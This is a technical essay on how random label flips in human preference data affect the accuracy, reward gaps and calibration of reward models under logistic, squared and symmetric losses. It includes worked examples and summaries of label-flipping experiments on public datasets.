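# Robust losses and the calibration of reward models trained on noisy preference labels

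## Preference labels, label noise and calibration

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt, giving higher scores, called rewards, to the responses people would prefer. Developers of language models train reward models on human comparisons of pairs of responses. They then use the rewards to pick the best of several responses, or to train the language model further through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The difference between two responses' rewards also implies the probability that a person will prefer one to the other.

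Some of the human comparisons are wrong because annotators misread, get tired or click the wrong button. Robust losses, a family of training objectives from classification theory, keep the ordering of responses correct despite these errors, but only some of them also keep the probabilities correct.

### From a comparison to a probability

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly careful way of collecting comparisons. Three to five annotators see a prompt and two responses from different language models. Each annotator has seven options: to rate either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or to mark neither as valid. The researchers drop any pair that an annotator marked as invalid, keep the three judgments closest to each other, and discard the pair if those three still differ widely. They then average the three judgments and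 exclude pairs whose average rounds to zero from training.

This cleaning changes the data considerably. For an earlier dataset from the same group, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa rose from 0.489 on the raw judgments to 0.878 after all the filtering. Most datasets get less care, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of only 73% and 76% from two early RLHF projects. Reward models are usually trained on a single bit per pair, which records which response won.

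The standard bridge from rewards to probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version given by the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of both. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r gives

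P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function. Only the reward gap r₁ − r₂ matters. A gap of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 means 0.73, and a gap of about 2.2 means 0.9. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The logistic curve rests on an assumption about how annotators' biases vary, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution across the population, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a standard normal distribution, the formula changes, and a probability of 0.9 corresponds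 to a utility gap of 1.28 instead of 2.2. The order of the responses is the same under both assumptions.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly to find the better one, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is true for choosing the better response but not for estimating probabilities, because doubling every reward keeps the order the same while raising a predicted probability of 0.9 to about 0.99.

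Their paper also points out that in reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response, and only once. In a public ranking of chatbots, by contrast, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, so each model has a long record. A single vote doesn't show how often people prefer one response to another, so the network has to estimate this from similar pairs. For the same reason, an evaluator with one vote per pair can check predicted probabilities only over groups of pairs.

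### Reward modelling as classification

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so reward modelling is a form of binary classification. Let the label y be +1 if the first response of the pair wins and −1 if the second does. The classifier's score is the reward gap, g(1, 2) = r₁ − r₂. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both the label and the gap, so their product stays the same. This product is the margin, z = y(r₁ − r₂). It is positive when the rewards agree with the label, and all the losses considered here are functions of it. The Bradley-Terry model leads to the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−z).

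Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, build their treatment of label errors on this sign change. Write η for the clean preference probability, the chance that an error-free label favours the first response. Under class-conditional noise, an error depends only on the clean label and on nothing else about the pair. A clean +1 turns into −1 with probability ε₊, and a clean −1 turns into +1 with probability ε₋. A recorded label can favour the first response in two ways: the clean label did so and survived, or the clean label favoured the second response and flipped. The noisy preference probability is the sum of the two:

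η̃ = (1 − ε₊)η + ε₋(1 − η).

With symmetric noise, both rates equal a single flip rate ε, and the expression becomes

η̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

If a pair has η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, 90 of every 100 labels would favour the first response without errors. Errors flip 18 of these to the second response and 2 of the other 10 to the first, so 74 labels favour the first response and η̃ = 0.74.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½). Symmetric noise therefore multiplies every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, here 0.6, and the probability stays on the same side of one half as long as ε is below one half. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove the corresponding formula for any number of classes. Their formula allows the flip rate to vary between inputs, provided that every wrong label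 is equally likely. The most likely label for each input then stays the same, but the amount of shrinkage varies.

### Unequal flip rates and the order of display

Annotators may well err more in one direction than the other, for instance by favouring whichever response they read last. Unequal flip rates are more serious than equal ones because they can push η̃ to the wrong side of one half. Nishimori and colleagues give a lemma that seems to remove this problem. They state that, for any score that changes sign when the two responses are swapped, training with unequal flip rates is equivalent to training with the single rate πε₊ + (1 − π)ε₋, where π is the share of pairs whose clean label is +1.

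Their proof has two steps. The first shows that swapping the responses in any subset of the pairs, and reversing the labels to match, leaves the expected loss exactly the same because the margin does not change. In the second step, a coin toss determines whether to swap each pair. After the tosses, half of the clean labels are +1, and the flip rate is the same for both labels.

That last equality holds on average over all pairs but not necessarily for each pair, and the guarantee for symmetric losses that the paper then invokes requires it for each pair. For example, suppose a dataset has one pair, response A always appears first, people prefer A with probability η = 0.4, and the flip rates are ε₊ = 0 and ε₋ = 0.49, both within the range the lemma allows. Then η̃ = 0.4 + 0.49 × 0.6, which is about 0.69, so most recorded labels favour A even though most people prefer B. Under the lemma's single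 rate of 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294, η̃ would be about 0.46, and most labels would still favour B. Randomly swapping the order of the responses after labelling does not help, because the label moves with the response.

The reduction holds for each pair separately if the order of display is independent of content. Suppose A appears first half of the time and people's real preferences do not depend on the order. Errors in A's favour and errors in B's favour then both occur at the average rate, (ε₊ + ε₋)/2. In the example this rate is 0.245, so η̃ for A is 0.45 and B keeps its majority. The order need not be perfectly balanced, since with these rates the majority reverses only when A comes first in more than about 60% of showings. A flip rate of 0.49 is also extreme. With ε₋ = 0.2 and ε₊ = 0, a fixed order reverses only close contests, where η is between 0.375 and 0.5.

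The paper's experiments do not test this condition. A simulation with unequal flip rates confirms the first step of the proof, that the loss stays the same under random swapping. Every pair in the simulation has a certain winner, so flip rates below one half could not have reversed a majority. The experiments on images and language models flip labels at equal rates.

Real datasets are nearly balanced between first and second responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons: annotators may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. Random display order would turn the first effect, a position bias, into symmetric noise. The second explanation would mean that display order depended on content. Separate helpfulness ratings also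 favour the second response (39.3% against 33.9%), which is consistent with uneven placement but does not rule out a reading-order effect in both tasks. The later HelpSteer3-Preference shows almost no overall preference for either position. Data collectors have to randomise the order before annotators see the pairs, because shuffling a finished dataset does not change the loss.

Randomizing the display order averages out only errors that depend on position. Nishimori and colleagues motivate unequal error rates with the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. This bias remains whichever position the GPT-4 response is in, so the errors depend on the pair itself and the averaging argument does not apply.

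### What a loss can guarantee

The three properties of losses discussed below all concern the minimiser, which is the prediction with the smallest expected loss given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

A loss is strictly proper if its only minimiser is the true probability of the label it is trained on. The squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, is an easy case. If the outcome is 1 with probability η, the expected loss is

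η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only at p = η. The logistic loss is also strictly proper once σ converts the reward gap into a probability.

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant for every margin z. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z) is an example, with a constant of 1. Symmetric flips leave the minimisers of such a loss where they were, which is the source of its robustness. (The term refers to the shape of the loss. Symmetric noise is a matter of equal flip rates.)

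A loss is classification-calibrated if its minimiser picks the more probable label, so that the minimising gap is positive when η is above one half and negative when η is below. Researchers commonly treat this as a minimum requirement for a classification loss. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, found a simple test for symmetric losses. A symmetric loss passes if its infimum over positive margins is lower than its infimum over zero and negative margins. The sigmoid loss passes because these values are 0 and 0.5, respectively.

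The word "calibrated" in this name is misleading, because a classification-calibrated loss guarantees the sign of the gap but not its size. Charoenphakdee and colleagues list the minimisers of several common losses. Four of these, for a single pair with clean labels, show how much the size can vary.

| Loss | Formula | Minimising gap | Gap at η = 0.9 | Recovers η | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
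| Logistic | log(1 + e^−z) | log(η / (1 − η)) | 2.2 | yes | no |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 2η − 1 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | +1 or −1 | 1 | no | no |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^z) | +1 or −1, if scores stay within [−1, 1] | 1 | no | yes |

All four losses are classification-calibrated. With the hinge and sigmoid losses, a pair with η = 0.51 gets the same gap as one with η = 0.99, so no later conversion can recover the difference. The squared loss keeps this information, but η must be calculated from its gap as (gap + 1)/2. For example, a gap of 0.8 corresponds to η = 0.9, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula would give 0.69.

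A loss cannot be both strictly proper and insensitive to label noise, as Olmin and Lindsten prove. A strictly proper loss trained on recorded labels is minimised only by the noisy label probability η̃, which differs from the clean probability η whenever the noise has any effect. Olmin and Lindsten exclude from their analysis losses that take the flip rate as an input, because that rate is seldom known.

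### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the first response wins 80% of the time among pairs for which the model predicts 0.8. Calibration is a weaker condition than predicting η correctly for every pair. For example, if half the pairs in a group have η = 0.9 and the other half have η = 0.5, a model that predicts 0.7 for all of them is calibrated on the group but wrong about every pair.

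The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into M bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |freqₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ of the n predictions fall into bin m, confₘ is their average stated probability, and freqₘ is the share of them that came true. If a model says 0.9 for 100 pairs and 74 of them go that way, the bin contributes a gap of 0.16.

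Most preference datasets store the winner in a fixed position, which can distort calibration measurements. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, the preferred item always comes second, and the calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. If the evaluator takes the probability given to the stored winner, every prediction above one half counts as correct, so the observed frequency in those bins is 100%. Shen and colleagues fix this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite outcomes.

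A reward model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for ranking responses. A model that gives every response the same reward always predicts a 0.5 probability that the first response wins. If the dataset contains every pair in both orders, the first response wins exactly half of the time, so the model's ECE is zero.

The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a model distinguishes between pairs. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, the strictly proper loss used above, and lower scores are better. Suppose every pair has a favourite that is preferred with probability η = 0.9. The constant model scores 0.25, while a model that predicts 0.9 for the favourite scores 0.09. No model can reduce the expected score below η(1 − η) = 0.09.

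Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. It ignores the size of the gap, so an accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) computed the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model must find the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models were mostly accurate too, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The correlation is little evidence about the effects of label noise, which can harm calibration or accuracy without harming both.

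### Calibrated to what?

Every calibration figure depends on whose judgments supply the observed frequencies, and for preference data there are three candidates.

Calibration is easiest to measure against the recorded labels because they are already available. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that output uncertainty estimates, defines calibration by the true preference probabilities but uses empirical frequencies because the true probabilities are unknown in practice. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, comparing predictions with these frequencies measures calibration to the noisy preference probabilities η̃.

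Someone worried about label noise cares about calibration on error-free labels, and two models can rank differently on those than on the recorded labels. Over many pairs like the running example, a model that states 0.74 has an ECE of 0 on recorded labels and 0.16 on clean ones, while a model that states 0.9 has an ECE of 0.16 on recorded labels and 0 on clean ones. The Brier ranking also reverses. On recorded labels, the model that states the correct clean probability of 0.9 scores 0.218, which is worse than the other model's 0.192. An evaluator with only noisy test data would therefore reject the model that is better on clean labels.

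The third candidate is the fraction of the annotator population that prefers the first response. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* and treat disagreement as information about the population. They train a weighted set of reward functions and require that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions favouring a response match the fraction of annotators who favour it.

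If a dataset records one error-free vote per pair from a randomly drawn annotator, the share of people who prefer the first response equals η. The two can differ when the dataset combines votes. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response and a dataset stores the majority of three error-free votes. The stored label then favours that response with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.972. A model perfectly calibrated to such labels overstates how much people agree, even though the votes contain no errors.

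When people disagree about the labels, expected calibration error (ECE) measured against the majority label can be large even for an ideal predictor that states the exact vote shares. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tested such a predictor on a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. The ideal predictor always names the majority's choice, so its accuracy is 100%, but its stated confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error. Preference data contain many such items. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons with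 four annotators each.

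## The ordinary logistic loss on flipped labels

Developers usually train reward models with the logistic loss and don't correct for label errors. Because this loss is strictly proper, its target on flipped labels is η̃ instead of η.

The harm from flipped labels depends on whether the model can set the reward gap for each pair independently. If it can, the flips distort only the predicted probabilities and leave the order of the responses unchanged. But a reward model must give each response a single score, so the gaps are not independent, and flips can also reverse the order.

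### Fitting each pair freely

Suppose the model can choose the gap g for one pair without regard to any other. A share η̃ of the recorded labels favours the first response, so the expected loss is

η̃ log(1 + e^−g) + (1 − η̃) log(1 + e^g).

The derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − η̃. It is zero only where σ(g) = η̃, and because the second derivative σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) is always positive, this point is the unique minimum. The minimising gap is therefore the log-odds of the recorded label,

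g̃ = log(η̃ / (1 − η̃)).

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same loss but trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In the running example, with η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The model is calibrated to the recorded labels, but its error on clean labels is

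η − η̃ = ε(2η − 1),

or 0.16 here. The error is zero for an evenly matched pair and grows to ε for a pair with a certain winner. It always pulls the prediction towards one half, so the model is underconfident about clean labels. With a constant flip rate and fine enough bins, the expected calibration error on clean labels is ε times the average of |2η − 1|. If half of the pairs have η = 0.9 and the other half have η = 0.6, a flip rate of 0.2 produces an error of 0.10.

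The effect on the gap itself is less even. In terms of the clean gap g, the learned gap is

g̃ = log[((1 − ε)e^g + ε) / (εe^g + 1 − ε)].

This function is increasing, so a wider clean gap always gives a wider learned gap. Near zero, it multiplies the gap by about 1 − 2ε, but wide gaps shrink far more because g̃ cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). At a flip rate of 0.2, this ceiling is 1.39. A clean gap of 0.5 becomes 0.30, a gap of 2.2 becomes 1.05, and a gap of 5 becomes 1.36. If a response always wins on clean labels, training on those labels would push its gap to infinity, but training on flipped labels limits the gap to the ceiling.

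### Olmin and Lindsten's three propositions

Olmin and Lindsten prove three general statements about the noisy probabilities. All three proofs use the fact that symmetric flips mix the clean probabilities with a uniform distribution. With two classes, the uniform part has weight 2ε, because η̃ = (1 − 2ε)η + 2ε · ½.

Proposition 3.1 states that the clean and noisy probabilities have the same decision boundaries. For a given input, the mixing applies the same increasing linear function to every class's probability, which preserves the order of the classes and any ties. A classifier that learns the noisy probabilities exactly is therefore as accurate on clean labels as one that learns the clean probabilities.

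By Proposition 3.2, the noisy probabilities have higher entropy on average, which means the label is more uncertain. Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture has higher entropy than the weighted average of its parts' entropies. Here the clean distribution is mixed with the uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy, so the mixture must have higher entropy than the clean distribution. In the running example, entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits.

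Proposition 3.3 shows that the noisy probabilities are not calibrated to clean labels. The previous two results don't establish this, because errors among inputs with the same prediction could cancel. But wherever the noise has any effect, the clean probability of the most likely label is strictly higher than the noisy one. The errors in each group therefore have the same sign, and the average clean frequency exceeds the stated probability.

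Olmin and Lindsten illustrate the difference with a small neural network that separates two rings of points. They flip 20% of the training labels and stop training early to prevent memorisation. The network's accuracy on clean test data is 0.984, compared with 0.992 for one trained on clean labels, but its predicted probabilities are visibly closer to 0.5.

Early stopping matters because the propositions describe the minimiser, not what a network learns from a finite dataset. In another experiment, the same researchers trained networks on images of handwritten digits with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted. Within 500 passes through the data, the networks fitted almost every training label, including the wrong ones, and accuracy on clean test images declined. A reward model that memorised its labels would be overconfident instead of underconfident. Reward models are prone to this because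 most preference pairs have a single label, and a model can lower its training loss indefinitely by widening the reward gap in each pair in the recorded direction. Experiments that flip real preference labels can show which of the two errors dominates in practice.

### The squared loss shrinks every gap equally

The squared loss (1 − z)² is a useful comparison. Up to a constant, its expected value on recorded labels is (g − (2η̃ − 1))², so the minimising gap is

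2η̃ − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1).

Label flips only multiply the gap by 1 − 2ε. In the running example, this factor is 0.6, so the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.48. The conversion (gap + 1)/2 turns 0.48 into 0.74, so models trained with the squared loss and the logistic loss learn the same noisy probability. Neither loss gives better calibration when the model can fit each pair freely.

They store that probability on different scales. Someone who knows the flip rate can correct all the gaps learned with the squared loss by dividing them by one number, but this doesn't work for the logistic loss, where wide gaps have shrunk by a larger factor than narrow ones.

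This uneven shrinkage matters when each gap must be the difference between two rewards, because flips can then change the order of the rewards that the logistic loss learns. Under the squared loss, flips rescale every target by the same factor, so the best-fitting rewards shrink by that factor and keep the order they would have had with clean labels. This holds for any set of pairs, as long as the model can multiply all its rewards by a constant.

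### Flipped probabilities do not fit a Bradley-Terry model

Reward gaps are differences between rewards, so the gap from B to D must equal the gap from B to C plus the gap from C to D. Wills and colleagues prove that a set of gaps comes from some assignment of rewards exactly when the gaps sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that if annotators have compared only some of the pairs, the gaps must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

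Clean Bradley-Terry probabilities meet this condition because their log-odds are differences of rewards, but flipped probabilities do not. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) writes the probability from a source with correctness rate q as qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ), where Δ is the true gap. Setting q = 1 − ε gives the formula for η̃. The paper also presents a second model of unreliable annotators, which only rescales the true gap. Rescaling preserves the order because the rescaled gaps still add up.

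Flips are different because they cap the learned gap. With a flip rate of 0.1, no response can win more than 90% of recorded comparisons against another, so the recorded odds never exceed 9 to 1. Suppose B beats C and C beats D, each with recorded odds of 5 to 1. A Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds and predicts that B beats D with odds of 25 to 1, which is above the cap.

Any three responses with different true rewards break the condition at any flip rate between 0 and one half. This is because the curve relating g̃ to g bends downwards for positive gaps, so the learned gap for two steps taken together is smaller than the sum of the learned gaps for each step. The size of the violation varies greatly. At a flip rate of 0.1, the learned gaps for two steps of 0.5 in true reward add up to only 0.02 more than the learned gap for the direct comparison, while those for two steps of 2.4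 add up to 1.09 more.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives another way to see this. It shows that preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate sources, such as a good model and a bad one. Flipping some labels swaps the two sources in a fraction of the pairs. In the resulting mixture of swapped and unswapped pairs, the winning and losing responses are generally no longer independent, even though they are independent within each group.

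A larger network does not help. Wills and colleagues split the excess loss of a score-based model into a part that shrinks as the network grows and a part that depends only on how far the preferences violate the triangle condition. They prove that the second part cannot fall below a positive floor if the rewards are bounded and the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Flipped labels always meet the condition on the probabilities, because η̃ lies between ε and 1 − ε.

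Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, find a similar split for reward models that pool many annotators' votes. Their main lower bound counts majority cycles, in which most people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Symmetric flips of clean Bradley-Terry preferences never create such a cycle, because they don't change any majority, so this bound is zero here. They also give a bound based on the sum of the log-odds around each triangle. That bound is positive for flipped labels, so flips can make preferences impossible to fit with rewards even when every majority is correct.

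### A reversal with four responses

Flipped labels can also make the learned rewards rank responses in the wrong order. For example, four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4.8, 2.4 and 0. Annotators compare only three pairs: A with D, B with C, and C with D. The flip rate is 0.1, and the number of labels is unlimited.

If the labels were clean, these comparisons would be enough. The model would learn a gap of 5 from A to D, and 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 from B to D through C, so it would rank A just ahead of B. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, maximum likelihood (equivalent to minimising the logistic loss) recovers the true rewards under a broad range of comparison designs.

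With flips, the calculation runs as follows.

- A beats D in 89.5% of recorded labels instead of 99.3%. The learned gap is log(0.895/0.105), or about 2.14.
- B beats C in 83.3% of recorded labels instead of 91.7%, which gives a gap of 1.61.
- C beats D equally often, which gives another 1.61.

The learned gap from B to D is therefore 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22, which puts B 1.08 above A. The model predicts that B would beat A 75% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. Flips severely compress the single wide gap between A and D, but shrink each of the two narrower gaps between B and D much less.

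Nothing in the training data reveals the mistake, because the three comparisons form no closed loop and four rewards can therefore reproduce all three recorded frequencies exactly. The loss reaches its lowest possible value, and the model is perfectly calibrated to the recorded labels on every training pair and orders each of those pairs correctly. It misorders only a pair that nobody compared. More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but leave that pair in the wrong order.

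In this example, a flip rate of about 0.2% is enough for B to overtake A, far less than 10%. Clean labels favour D over A only 0.7% of the time, so even a few flipped labels noticeably change the log-odds of that pair.

The model can rank B above A even when the two are not close in quality. At a flip rate of 0.1, A's learned lead over D cannot exceed 2.20, however good A is. B's learned lead over D exceeds 2.20 if its true lead is more than about 2.93, split equally between B's lead over C and C's lead over D. With true rewards of 5 for A, 3 for B, 1.5 for C and 0 for D, people would prefer A to B 88% of the time, but the model would still rank B higher.

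The squared loss also puts B above A in the original example, but it does so even on clean labels. Its target gap there is 0.99 for A over D and 0.83 for each of B's two steps, which add up to 1.67. The order is wrong because clean Bradley-Terry probabilities do not add up on the scale that the squared loss uses. They do add up on the logistic loss's scale, but only when no labels are flipped.

### Comparing every pair equally often

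The order returns if annotators compare all six pairs equally often. To see why, take the derivative of the total expected loss with respect to the reward of one response i and set it to zero:

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ η̃ᵢⱼ.

The right-hand side is the win total of response i, the sum of its recorded win rates against all the other responses. The left-hand side is the win total the model predicts, and fitting the model makes the two equal. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its predicted total is also higher. The learned rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as their recorded win totals.

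Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any preferences, including those that don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. They call the average win rate the Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. Their theorem includes a small penalty on large rewards because the plain loss may have no minimum when some response always wins. Flipped labels remove this problem because every response then loses sometimes.

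Symmetric flips change win totals in a very regular way. If W is the clean win total of one of n responses, its recorded total is

(n − 1)ε + (1 − 2ε)W.

The same increasing function maps each response's clean total to its recorded total, so the order of the responses doesn't change. Under a clean Bradley-Terry model, that is also the order of the true rewards. In the example, A's total falls from 2.47 to 2.28 and B's from 2.36 to 2.19, so A stays ahead.

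The table gives the probability that the first response of each pair wins.

| Pair | True gap | Clean labels | Recorded labels | Prediction after three comparisons | Prediction after all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| A–C | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| A–D | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| B–C | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| B–D | 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
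| C–D | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Comparing all the pairs restores the order but not the probabilities. No set of rewards reproduces all six recorded frequencies, so the model can only approximate them. It predicts 0.93 for A against D, where the recorded frequency is 0.89, and 0.76 for C against D, where it is 0.83. These predictions match neither the clean nor the recorded labels. Minimizing the logistic loss yields η̃ only when the model can fit the pairs freely.

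According to Pukdee and colleagues, minimising the logistic loss selects the Bradley-Terry model closest to the recorded preferences. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. If some Bradley-Terry model fits all the compared pairs, the weights do not matter. Otherwise, the fitted model is a compromise, and changing which pairs annotators see changes it, even if nobody's preferences change.

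Adding the missing comparison does not always correct the ranking. If annotators compare A with B as often as each of the original three pairs, 54% of the new labels favour A, but the fitted model still puts B slightly ahead, with a predicted probability of 0.499 that A wins. The model gets this pair wrong even though most labels are correct for each of the four compared pairs.

Comparing every pair equally often preserves the order of the rewards under symmetric flips, but not under every kind of distortion. Xing's central example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a dataset that compares all three pairs equally often. Annotators easily notice the difference between the second and third responses but pay little attention to the other differences. For small δ, the log-odds in favour of the better response are 5δ for the second over the third and δ for each of the other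 pairs. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the learned rewards are approximately 2.67δ, 3.33δ and 0, so the second response ranks above the first. Unlike symmetric flips, uneven attention changes the order of the win totals, because the second response wins its easy comparison often enough to have more total wins than the best response.

### Comparisons in real datasets

In a proof, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compares every pair in a set of responses once and ranks the responses by the fraction of comparisons won. As the set grows, the top-ranked response becomes almost as good as the true best, even with Bradley-Terry noise in the labels. The paper's experiments sample 600 responses to each prompt and divide them into 300 separate pairs, whereas comparing every pair would take 179,700 comparisons per prompt.

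Ordinary preference datasets resemble the second arrangement because each response typically appears in one comparison, as Sun and colleagues point out. If the model had a separate, unrelated reward for each response, it could fit all these pairs freely, but its rewards could not be used to compare responses from different pairs. A neural network can compare them because it gives similar rewards to responses with similar features. Dong and colleagues make this explicit by treating responses with the same internal representation as one type. Comparisons involving different responses of the same types then act like repeated comparisons of A, B, C or D, and the gaps between types must add up.

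This makes the problem hard to detect. Xing's test checks for loops of comparisons whose log-odds do not sum to zero, but a dataset of separate pairs contains no loops between individual responses. Researchers would first need to group the responses or collect extra comparisons that close some loops.

Rankings of whole language models do contain loops. Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley-Terry model was true. Random variation would produce a share this high less than 1% of the time. Using scores alone made predictions only slightly worse, by about 0.0034 bits per vote, or 0.0013 after allowing for sampling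 noise.

The result shows that real votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model, but not that label flips are the reason. Xing notes that combining votes from different prompts and users can have the same effect. Flips are also a weak explanation for this dataset, because the largest log-odds are only about 1.8 and flips approximately rescale small gaps. A small average excess loss also doesn't guarantee the right order. In the four-response example with three comparisons, the excess loss was zero and the model still ranked B above A.

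## Experiments that flip labels in real preference data

Two studies flipped a known share of the labels in real datasets and trained reward models on the altered data with the logistic loss. In both, accuracy declined slowly and reward gaps shrank, much as the theory suggests. One also found that flips improved calibration, which the theory does not predict.

### Accuracy after random flips

Shen and colleagues used four public datasets. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, SafeRLHF covers safety, LMSYS holds user votes from Chatbot Arena, and UltraFeedback has labels from a language model. The researchers reversed each training label with a fixed probability, then trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs after training with 30% of labels flipped,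 as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |
| LMSYS | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |

These percentages make the models look better than they are, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means an accuracy of 66.5%, while keeping 79% means about 55%, which is most of the way down to the 50% expected from guessing.

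Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on HH-RLHF alone, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (a text encoder with 86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (a language model with 2 billion) for one pass through the data, using five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. Wu flipped only training labels. Test accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. At 50% the labels carry no information about preferences, and DeBERTa did no better than chance.

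Accuracy can fall only slightly even when a model orders many pairs differently. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the model ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between training runs.

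Random flips reduce a freely fitted model's accuracy when data is limited, because they weaken the signal while the random variation stays about as large. With unlimited data, they would not reduce it. For closely matched pairs, a flip rate of ε multiplies the preferred response's lead by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to detect that lead grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². This means about 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10% and 6.25 times as many at 30%, so flipping 30% of the labels is roughly equivalent to discarding 84% of the dataset.

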